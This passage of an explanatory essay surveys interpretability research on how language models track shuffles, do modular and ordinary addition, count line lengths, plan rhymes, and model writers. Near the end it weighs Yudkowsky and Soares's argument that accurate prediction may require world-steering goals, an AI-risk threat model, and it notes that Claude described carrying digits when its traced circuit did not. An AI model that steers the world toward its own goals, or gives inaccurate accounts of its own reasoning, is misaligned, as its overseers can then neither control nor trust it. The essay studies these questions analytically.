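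To get the final answer, the sequential method must compute B D A E C, the order after the third shuffle, but the associative method never uses that order. The associative method also needs fewer layers, because a transformer can combine neighbouring pairs of shuffles in one layer, pairs of pairs in the next, and so on. Seven layers are enough for a hundred shuffles, since they can combine up to 2⁷ = 128. The sequential method needs about one layer per shuffle, so a hundred shuffles would take far more than the 12 layers in the study's main model.

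A shortcut rules out half of the possible orders. Any shuffle is equivalent to a series of swaps of two objects, and for a given shuffle the number of swaps is either always even or always odd, which is called its parity. Shuffles 1, 3 and 4 are single swaps, and shuffle 2 takes two. The total is odd, so the final order must be one of the 60, out of 120, that an odd number of swaps can produce. A model that works out only this parity lowers its loss from log 120 = 4.79 nats to log 60 = 4.09. Parity is easy to calculate because the model only has to count the odd shuffles, regardless of their sequence. A transformer can do this in a few layers for a text of any length. Finding which of the 60 remaining orders is correct is harder.

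Li, Guo and Andreas predicted what probes and interventions would show for each of four algorithms. One is a parallel method that needs the same number of layers for any number of shuffles, which is possible in theory for three objects. Another first calculates the parity and then uses the associative method for the rest. In the patching test, they changed the first shuffle, which gives a different final order. They then restored the original activity at one layer, for all positions up to a chosen point, and checked whether the original answer came back. The number of positions they have to restore shows how far information about the first shuffle has travelled by that layer.

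| Algorithm | What probes should find | Stretch to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Correct order for one more shuffle per layer | Grows by one position per layer |
| Parallel | Correct order everywhere after a fixed number of layers | Restoring has no effect after those layers |
| Associative | Correct order for twice as many shuffles per layer | Doubles with each layer |
| Parity, then associative | As for associative, but with the parity available everywhere early on | Doubles, but after the early layers the parity of the answer stays wrong |

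The last entry applies when the changed shuffle reverses the parity. By the middle layers, the parity has already reached the final position, so restoring the earlier positions cannot correct it.

The trained models showed only two of these patterns, the associative one and the one with parity first, for both three and five objects. The probe results always matched the patching results. In the early layers of the parity models, some attention heads attended mainly to odd shuffles. In one model, the strongest such head gave odd shuffles significantly more attention at 90 percent of the sequence lengths tested, compared with at most 6 percent for any head in the associative models. For three objects, the parity models represented the six possible orders as the corners of a triangular prism, with the even orders on one triangular face and the odd orders on the other.

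The researchers point out that these signatures are necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm. The part of the parity models that chooses among the remaining orders seems brittle and may depend partly on memorised cases.

Chance affects which algorithm a model learns. Some models that differed only in the order of their training examples learned different algorithms. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity methods, whether or not they were pretrained. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative method, while those that started from random weights tended to learn the parity method. Model size made little difference.

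An earlier training task could also influence which method a model learned. Models that first learned to predict the next token in artificial documents, whose words were shuffles clustered by topic, always learned the associative method afterwards. Random documents did not have this effect. Training first on parity alone led to the parity method, even in pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one.

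Both kinds of model were trained on sequences of 100 shuffles and were almost perfect up to about that length, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer sequences. The associative models generally stayed accurate to greater lengths than the parity models. As the sequences grew longer, the parity models began to get the order wrong while still getting the parity right, whereas the associative models began to get both wrong at the same length. Tests at the training length could not have revealed this difference. It is not yet known whether language models use either method to follow situations in ordinary text.

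### Clocks and pizzas

Both of these algorithms combine shuffles in the same branching pattern. Networks that learn modular addition can differ in the basic operation they use. Modular addition starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2.

In early 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer solved this task by rotation. The network places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number. Adding p to a number turns the point through k full circles and brings it back to the same place, so the circle does the wrapping automatically. To add b, one rotates the point for a by the angle wb. Rotating any point (x, y) by an angle θ gives (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ), so the result is

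(cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, cos wa sin wb + sin wa cos wb) = (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b))

The network then gives each possible answer c a score by multiplying the coordinates of this point by those of the point for c and adding the products:

score(c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc = cos w(a + b − c)

This is highest when c is the correct answer. On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. These angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, the position of 2. This "clock" method requires the network to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by attention weights.

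Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found another method in similar networks trained with p = 59. It starts from the same circle but takes the average of the two points:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

On the 12-hour clock, 8 and 6 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies inside the circle at 210 degrees. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, the midpoint lies at 30 degrees. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the network has to compute which line is closest to the midpoint. This is like finding which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint, so the algorithm is called "pizza".

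Doubling the angle maps opposite directions to the same direction. For example, 30° and 210° become 60° and 420°, which are the same direction. A feed-forward layer can approximate the doubling with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. It computes each absolute value by adding max(0, x) and max(0, −x), without multiplying the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by checking the layer's output for every input, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later explained that the layer does it through a form of numerical integration.

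The final scores of the two methods differ by one factor:

| Method | Score for answer c |
|---|---|
| Clock | cos w(a + b − c) |
| Pizza | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| × cos w(a + b − c) |

The additional factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on the difference between the two numbers and is irrelevant to their sum. If the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, like 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre and the method gives no answer. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

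The researchers used this factor to tell the methods apart. They measured how much the score of the correct answer varied among pairs with the same difference, as a share of its variation among all pairs. This share was 0.17 in a network with fixed attention weights and 0.85 in an ordinary transformer, which suggests that the first used the pizza method and the second the clock method. The researchers also compared the effects of small changes to each input. In the pizza method, the same change to the representation of a or b has the same effect on the score, while in the clock method the effects generally differ. The average similarity between the effects was 99 percent in the network with fixed attention and 33 percent in the ordinary transformer.

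The researchers also removed all but one circle from the first network. The pizza formula then accounted for 99 percent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for 75 percent. The network was right 33 percent of the time with one circle and 91 percent of the time with three.

Zhong and colleagues could move a network from one method to the other by gradually changing how much it could use attention. Strong attention favoured the clock method and weak attention the pizza method, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to the clock. However, only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly placed the numbers on circles. The two methods are also more alike when described more abstractly, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) classes both as approximate versions of the Chinese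 remainder theorem.

### How pretrained models add ordinary numbers

These networks learned only modular addition, whereas a language model learns to add along with everything else in its training text. Researchers have given three explanations of how language models add.

Ameisen and colleagues used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1.

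The last-digit feature was also active in texts without an explicit sum. In a list of academic references, for example, a journal's volume number and the year before its first volume add up to the year of publication. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) described arithmetic in Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J models as a "bag of heuristics". They found that about 200 neurons per layer, in the middle and late layers, were enough to produce the correct answers. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron was active because the result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to different patterns, such as whether the first number was even.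 Each neuron had only a small effect, but together they made 158 the most likely answer.

The researchers sorted 91 percent of the most important neurons into such types. Switching off the neurons of one type at a time lowered accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and lowered it less on other sums. When the models answered wrongly, the relevant heuristics were present, but their neurons gave the correct answer too little support. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor memorise individual sums. They acknowledge that people chose the categories and that the model may use different ones.

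Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied some of the same models and reached a different conclusion. They found that a model represents a number by a straight-line component, which grows with the number, and four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalised helix because a line and a circle together make a helix. A number's position on the circle with period 10 gives its last digit, and its position on the circle with period 2 gives whether it is even.

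To test this, they replaced the model's activity for the first number in a sum with the helix's approximation of the activity for a different number, then measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. The helix, which uses nine quantities, raised the score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the complete activity and 3.1 for a polynomial with nine terms. In GPT-J, attention heads carried the two numbers to the last position, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 built the helix for their sum, and later layers turned that helix into a token. The researchers suspect that the model builds this helix with the same trigonometric identity as the clock, but they could not isolate the step.

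The accounts could describe the same computation, one in terms of single neurons and the other in terms of what the neurons produce together. For example, a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a simple rule and also detects a position on the circle with period 10. Finding a bag of separate rules therefore does not necessarily mean that the model lacks a general algorithm, even though such rules are what one would expect without one.

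*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this so far. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 to 8, the number for August, to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle, which it could have rotated to find the answer, as the clock method does. The researchers showed this by copying the relevant part of the model's activity into an ordinary addition prompt. In more than 60 percent of cases, the model then output the expected number, such as 14, or that number plus 100. Activity copied from some questions that the model had answered incorrectly also produced the right sum, so those errors came from converting the sum into a month.

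A group of 28 neurons in one layer performs much of this computation for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other feed-forward neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86 percent.

Each neuron on its own resembles the heuristics described by Nikankin and colleagues. In questions about time, one neuron combines a signal for starting hours that are multiples of 5 with a signal for additions of 1, 6, 11 and so on. But the neurons also form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each neuron adds a small arrow to the circle with its group's period. For four hours after 18:00, the arrows on each circle add up to an arrow pointing to the position of 22. The circles with short periods make the result more precise. When the researchers switched off two neurons that distinguish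 odd from even, some of the probability moved to neighbouring answers.

So for addition in this model, the heuristics and the circles describe the same neurons at different levels. The same would apply to the two paths in Claude, where the last-digit path would correspond to the circle with period 10 and the rough-size path to the line or the larger circles. This is only an inference, because Feucht and colleagues studied a single model. They may also have missed some neurons with large periods, and they did not analyse how the model turns 14 into February.

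The agreement may not extend to other kinds of arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were specific to that operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix worked worse than a general statistical summary of the same size for multiplying by 1.5 or dividing by 5.

The algorithm a model can use also depends on how numbers are split into tokens. In these experiments each number was a single token, but some models read and write long numbers one digit at a time. They write the leftmost digit first, so they need the carry from columns they have not yet written. The school method works from right to left and would provide the carry too late.

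*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. A shorter sum, 123 + 392 + 136, illustrates its explanation. The hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens digits to 14 and the units digits to 11. Together, the tens and units columns contribute 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51 to the hundreds. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the first digit of the answer is 5 + 1 = 6, and the full answer is 651.

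According to Wen and colleagues, the model keeps an approximate version of this continuous amount and then converts it into a whole number. A small error hardly matters at 1.51, but at 0.99 or 1.01 it can change the carry and make the digit wrong by one. The model's mistakes clustered around these whole-number thresholds. The school method avoids this problem because it carries only whole numbers. The study relies mainly on probes and maps of the model's activity, so its evidence about the steps is less direct than the evidence from the Llama experiments.

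### Where to break a line

Language models also calculate in texts that don't mention numbers. If a text has a fixed line width, the model can predict line breaks accurately only if it keeps track of how many characters are already on the line and whether the next word will fit. A token doesn't show how many characters it has, so the model must have learned this. Suppose the earlier lines are up to 60 characters wide and the current one has 54. A space and "barn" will fit, but "building" has to go on the next line.

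*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates the space left on a line of text, an example used by Astral Codex Ten. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the total as a position on a curved surface with few dimensions. Different features cover different parts of this surface, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to different locations. Attention heads then twist the surface to estimate how much space is left.

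A simplified version with a single circle shows how rotation can measure a distance. The current count i is a point on the circle at angle wi, and the line width m is a point at angle wm. Rotating the count's point by a further angle wr and taking its dot product with the width's point gives cos w(i + r − m), which is highest when exactly r characters are left on the line. This is the clock's scoring formula with the line width in place of the candidate answer. An attention head can make this comparison because it also matches queries to keys with a dot product. Several heads with different rotations could cover different distances from the end of the line.

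The model still has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues found that it represents these two estimates in perpendicular directions. On a graph with the space on one axis and the word length on the other, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't, so a linear calculation is enough to decide. Interventions supported this account. The researchers also found character sequences that disrupt the count and compared them to visual illusions.

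Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same representation in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models. They report that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small transformer as it learns to predict line breaks. A curve representing the character count appeared at about the time the model's predictions became accurate. Removing the part of the activity that held the count made no difference early in training, but removing it increased the loss more and more as the curve formed.

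## Planning ahead and the claim that prediction requires steering

Predicting a line break depends on a word that the model hasn't produced yet. Other predictions depend on words much further ahead. A poet who wants to end a line with "rabbit" chooses the earlier words to lead up to it, so a model could predict those words better by working out the ending first.

### Why the loss can reward work on later tokens

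Suppose that after "His hunger was", half of all poets are heading for "rabbit" and half for "habit". If 60 percent of those heading for "rabbit" write "like" next, and 10 percent of those heading for "habit" do, then

P(like) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

A model could reach 35 percent by representing both endings and the ways of getting to each, or it could have learned the figure directly from similar lines. The loss on this token would be the same either way.

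The architecture provides another reason to compute things early. Attention lets later positions read activity from earlier ones, so work done at one position can lower the loss at another. Write θᵢ for the weights as used at position i, and ℓⱼ for the loss on the prediction made at position j. The gradient of the total loss is

Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, summed over all j ≥ i

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) point out in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that the terms with j > i reward activity at position i for being useful later. They call it pre-caching when the model computes something for later positions that does not help with the current prediction. The alternative is "breadcrumbs", features that the model computes for the current prediction and that also turn out to help later. In "The French president flew home to", for example, a feature for France helps to predict "president"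 and can help again with "Paris".

To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained some transformers without the terms for later positions. These "myopic" models can still read earlier activity, but training never shapes that activity for later use. In one artificial task, each position contains a random number x and a bit. The correct output is x if the bit is 0, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if the bit is 1. A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing sin(10x) at every position in its first layer and adding the previous ten values in its second.

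Normal training produced this solution, and probes found sin(10x) after the first layer. When the bit was 1 at 30 percent of positions, the normal model had a scaled loss of 0.003. The myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. The normal model stored the sin(10x) values even when the bit was 1 at only 1 percent of positions, so about 90 percent of them were never used.

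Ordinary text gave a much smaller difference. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and measured these losses:

| Version | Loss in nats per token |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Reading earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model achieves 1.93 nats, or 94 percent, of that reduction. Breadcrumbs therefore account for most of the benefit in a model this small. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, myopic training raised the loss more in larger models.

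Features can also appear at positions where they are useless, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Weights that compute a feature where it helps will often compute it elsewhere too. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) split the gradient into parts for the immediate prediction, later positions and this weight sharing, then measured how much each part contributed to the internal board representation of a model trained on Othello moves.

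For squares that don't affect the next legal moves, the contribution of the immediate prediction was indistinguishable from zero. The other two parts both contributed, and weight sharing had the larger estimated contribution. The model also represented these squares less accurately than the squares that mattered for the next move. This may explain why the Othello model tested by Vafa, Chang and colleagues tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves.

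Pre-caching is much more limited than planning a sentence. A model that stores sin(10x) has computed a value for use in later predictions, but it has not selected any future output.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and deleting this representation may change the answer. But predicting "is" doesn't depend on which city is the capital, so only the first condition would hold.

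Under this definition, reading a future word from a model's activity is not enough to show planning. A probe could predict the later outputs of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but writing that sequence requires no planning. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that a hidden state can reveal possible continuations because the model has worked out their consequences, because the state encodes general relations in the environment, or because the decoder has learned to reconstruct the continuations.

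*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports the best-known evidence that meets both conditions, from circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line-break token, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

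Changing these features changed the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit". Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme itself, the line ended in "jaguar". They also suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green" at different positions in the prompt, but this affected the final word only at the newline.

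The planned word also influenced the words before it. In the traced circuit, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which promoted "like". Suppressing "rabbit" removed the comparison and produced a sentence that suited "habit". Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green".

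"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not plan in the others, or the substitute network used for tracing may lack the relevant features. The experiments show that the model can plan a line, but not how often it does.

### Tests in other models

Small models can rhyme without planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last word.

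The same model did plan in some programming tasks. When it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, it wrote a comma after the name of the list, which left room for an instruction containing the index 1. A feature for this "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) injected a rhyming word at the newline in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights and let each model write the whole next line. In one version, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, but the line's ending did not change to rhyme with it. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the injected word and keeps the poem's original rhyme.

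This test could have missed a plan stored in another form, because Jacopin had selected features that directly promote a word as output. Jacopin therefore ran a further test in Gemma 2 2B, replacing all the activity at the newline with activity from a poem identical except for its rhyme. The line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the result for Claude extends, not as a refutation of it.

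Larger models differ in where they take the rhyme from. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the rhyme at the newline in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested. When they replaced the newline's activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, up to 63 percent of lines in Gemma 3 27B changed to the new rhyme, but there was almost no effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. Those two models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout, even though it was also available at the newline. In Gemma, a handful of attention heads moved the rhyme to the newline around layer 30, and later layers used it from there.

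A model that goes back to the rhyme word could still choose its other words to suit the rhyme. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in all 23 models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion weights. They took the average difference in activity between lines with two different rhymes and added it to the model's activity at the end of a couplet's first line. This changed both the final rhyme and the words leading up to it. For instance, after "And stood for years, enduring", Gemma 2 9B switched from "every trick" to "sun and rain".

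Maar and colleagues also deleted the first line and the last word of each couplet, then asked the models to supply the last word again. The models no longer had a first line to rhyme with, but they still chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The remaining words must therefore have made that rhyme more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights. Editing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme in the larger models, but the words written under the edit led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Circuit tracing suggested that the models wrote most of the second line with little planning, then retrieved the rhyme by attending to the first line as they neared the end.

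The same models did plan over one or two words. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". Features for "accountant" were active at this point, and suppressing them made "an" less likely. Only the model with 14 billion weights reliably chose "an" where it was correct, and the two smallest always chose "a".

The results for couplets conflict less than they seem to. Changing activity at the rhyme word is close to changing the prompt, so it would also affect a model that uses the required rhyme as it writes without selecting an ending in advance. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carry the rhyme contribute mainly towards the end of the line. For most of the open models, the experiments show that the rhyme affects some of the words before it. The evidence that a model selects a particular word before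 starting the line comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku. All of these models are much weaker than today's best.

### What a low loss guarantees and what training finds

Since a passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, a perfect next-token predictor would generate whole passages with the right frequencies, including rhyming couplets. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) extends this to imperfect models. It considers yes-or-no tests on some real text followed by k more tokens, such as whether two lines rhyme or whether a calculation is correct.

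If a test can tell the model's passages from real ones, it can also be used to improve the model. Let d be 1 when a passage fails the test and 0 when it passes, and let α be how much more often the model's passages fail than real ones, averaged over positions. One makes failing passages less likely by setting

q′(passage) ∝ q(passage) × e^(−αd)

where q is the model's probability for the next k tokens. Applying this to suitable blocks of text lowers the average next-token loss by at least α²/4k. If real 20-token passages fail 5 percent of the time and the model's fail 40 percent, then α = 0.35 and the loss can fall by at least 0.0015 nats per token.

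Cao and Vempala show that a somewhat larger network can carry out this correction. So if we train networks of increasing size until the next one improves the loss by less than a small threshold, no test of bounded size can distinguish the resulting model's k-token passages from real text by more than the chosen margin. This works without knowing the tests in advance, and the required network size does not depend on the length of the document.

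The proof covers recurrent networks and assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible at each size. It also lets the network's running time grow exponentially with k. With a realistic limit on computation, a model cannot predict some text accurately. For example, a person can choose two large primes, multiply them and then write "The prime factors of" followed by the product and the two primes. A predictor receives the product first and has to factor it, which is believed to be infeasible for large enough numbers. Where accurate prediction is feasible, the theorem implies that the output will appear planned under these tests, but a model could achieve this with or without an explicit plan.

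*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows how training can fail to find the lowest loss even on an easy problem, in this case finding a path through a graph. Suppose three chains of points start from S: A–B–C, D–E–F and G–H–I. A model receives the connections in scrambled order and has to write the path from S to F, which is D, E, F. It has to look ahead to find which chain contains F before it can choose D.

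During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, a method known as teacher forcing. Once D appears in the text, the model can find E by following the only remaining connection, and then F in the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintentional cues.

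The shortcut leaves only the first step for the model to learn. Guessing that step gives a loss of log 3 = 1.10 nats, so planning would still lower the loss. But the later tokens no longer provide a training signal for working out the whole path, and learning the first step from its own token alone is hard. Both a transformer and Mamba, a different architecture, failed on new graphs of the same kind. Training the model to predict several answer tokens without seeing the earlier ones solved the problem in some settings. The failures are compatible with the proof by Cao and Vempala, which assumes that training reaches the minimum loss.

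### Does prediction require steering?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction, make the stronger claim that accurate prediction probably requires internal parts that steer. In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, they imagine a transcript in which a physics professor thinks silently and then answers a student's question. They argue that to predict a new answer accurately, an AI has to reason about physics at least as well as the professor, and that to do this it would have to direct its attention to the most relevant parts of the problem. They add that the best way to predict something is often "to steer the world in a direction that will fulfill those predictions", as a scientist does by designing and running an experiment.

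In this argument, "steering" covers several abilities that each need separate evidence. Language models direct their own computation. In the Qwen3 models, features that respond to the approaching end of a line direct attention back to the rhyme. But a fixed rule can do this without comparing different ways of thinking or pursuing a goal. Planning a line goes further, because a representation of the ending influences the choice of earlier words. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in some poems, though the outcome it plans for is a word in its own text.

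Planning ahead is very different from acting to make the world more predictable, which pretraining doesn't directly reward. The next token comes from a fixed training text, whatever the model predicted. If the model gives "like" a high probability but the poet wrote "a", the model receives "a" and has to continue from there. Its predictions can't make the rest of the text easier to predict, so the gradient doesn't favour trying to do so. A scientist, by contrast, can produce new data by running an experiment. A model could still develop a tendency to influence the world as a by-product of other abilities, but not because that tendency improved its predictions during pretraining.

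Reinforcement learning changes this, because the model's own words become part of its input and affect its reward. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may face more pressure to plan when their earlier outputs have consequences for them later. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the question about pure predictors moot, since developers now also train models to complete tasks.

One reply to the claim that prediction requires steering is that gradient descent learns simple heuristics long before it learns long-range optimisation. A long-range optimiser needs a model of the world, a way to predict the consequences of each possible output, and a way to choose the output that best serves a distant goal. These parts are of little use until they work together. A heuristic that covers one common case lowers the loss immediately, and each such heuristic leaves less for a general optimiser to gain.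 If training rewards behaviour that needs no long-range goal, the simplest mechanism for that behaviour is unlikely to contain one.

Several of the experiments fit this account. The smallest Qwen3 models always wrote "a", which is right most of the time. The path-finding models learned to follow connections but not to look for the goal. Hanna and Ameisen propose that models learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways of lowering the loss. They found different mechanisms for articles and couplets instead of one general planner.

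But the reply is about which abilities appear first, and the heuristics that appear first may not be enough later. For example, existing rules may not cover the professor's new answer. Planning for "an" became more reliable as the Qwen3 models grew, and myopic training hurt performance more in larger Pythia models. Better prediction will therefore plausibly bring more planning within a text. This reasoning doesn't extend to planning to change the world, because during pretraining even a perfectly executed plan of that kind would not change the next token.

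## Modelling the writer, and the actress who predicts drunks

People wrote most of the text that models learn from, and what they write next depends on what they know, want and feel. A physicist and a five-year-old would finish the sentence "The sky is blue because" differently, so a model that has inferred which of them is writing can predict the ending better. It could base its prediction on a description of the writer, or run something like the writer's thinking. People disagree about which is more likely, and about whether a model that predicts someone's state also enters that state.

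### Predicting a writer and being one

Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. His examples include factoring the product of two large primes and predicting a list of hashes, each followed by its original text. A hash is a code that a computer can easily calculate from a text but cannot practically turn back into it. Anyone can produce such a list by choosing the texts first, but a predictor sees each hash first and would have to work out the text from it.

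Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to produce. A rap verse may take its writer an hour, but a model has to predict each token in a single pass through its layers. Yudkowsky also imagines someone making up random words and saying "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Predicting these words well takes insight into the speaker that the speaker doesn't need to say them. A mind that knew this person extremely well might give "mongo" a probability of 20 percent, for a loss of 1.6 nats. A model that treats it as one of 50,000 equally likely tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats.

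A model also has to predict people's mistakes, and it does this better by knowing about them than by making them itself. Suppose a writer gets a sum wrong 5 percent of the time, at random and always with the same wrong answer. The best prediction gives 95 percent probability to the right answer and 5 percent to the wrong one, with an expected loss of 0.199 nats. Now suppose the model also confuses the two answers 5 percent of the time, independently of the writer, and then gives 95 percent to the wrong one. Its expected loss rises to 0.331 nats.

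Yudkowsky concludes that GPTs face a harder task than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking as humans do. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit agrees that the task's difficulty doesn't stop at human level but rejects the comparison with being a human. Human brains also try to predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be just as hard. A physicist at a particle collider, for example, would have to predict the results of the collisions. Yudkowsky is therefore comparing perfect performance at predicting text with ordinary performance at being human.

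Kulveit adds that neither brains nor networks have unlimited resources, so knowing the ideal solution doesn't help much in predicting what either will do. Another participant in the debate illustrated this with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games probably hasn't learned to do that.

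Kulveit also separates random errors from systematic ones. A realistic predictor can't foresee random errors, but often the simplest way to predict a systematic error is to emulate the process behind it. A writer who always forgets to carry will add 36 and 59 and get 85. A model could predict this by running ordinary addition without the carry for this writer's sums, while still adding correctly elsewhere.

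A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* observes that the post supports a claim about the training task, while its title makes a claim about the models. The claim about the task is sound, because the loss keeps rewarding better prediction beyond human ability. But it leaves open whether a model predicts people by copying parts of their thinking.

### The actress in the bar

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more specific argument in *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, another page on the If Anyone Builds It website. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict all the drunks in a bar, each as an individual. The argument has these steps:

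1. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting particular people in particular contexts, not for imitating an average person.
2. The actress can learn to predict each drunk, and even act out her predictions, without becoming drunk.
3. If she did become drunk, her predictions would get worse. She might, for example, confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol.
4. So if someone continually adjusted her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would not make her drunk.
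5. People predict anger partly by letting themselves become a little angry, which works because human brains share the same basic structure. A language model starts out unlike any human and cannot use itself as a template.
6. There is therefore no good reason to expect that learning to predict people will put a model into their states or make it much like a human.

The first step is accurate for pretraining. Later training, called post-training, usually focuses on the replies of one character, the assistant, so an argument based on the need to predict many different people is weaker there.

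The actress's success shows that predicting a state doesn't require being in it. But she was already a sober adult when she entered the bar, and some critics doubt that she is a good analogy for a network that training builds from random weights.

The claim that drunkenness would spoil the actress's predictions is convincing because drunkenness impairs memory and reasoning in general. The random slips example gives the same result, since a predictor that also makes them has a higher loss. It is less obvious that anger, affection or curiosity would make a predictor worse, because they change what people attend to and choose, but a person in any of these states can still reason well. The claim also assumes that drunkenness affects all of her thinking. If only the part of her brain that predicts Alice worked in a drunken way, her predictions of Carol would not suffer.

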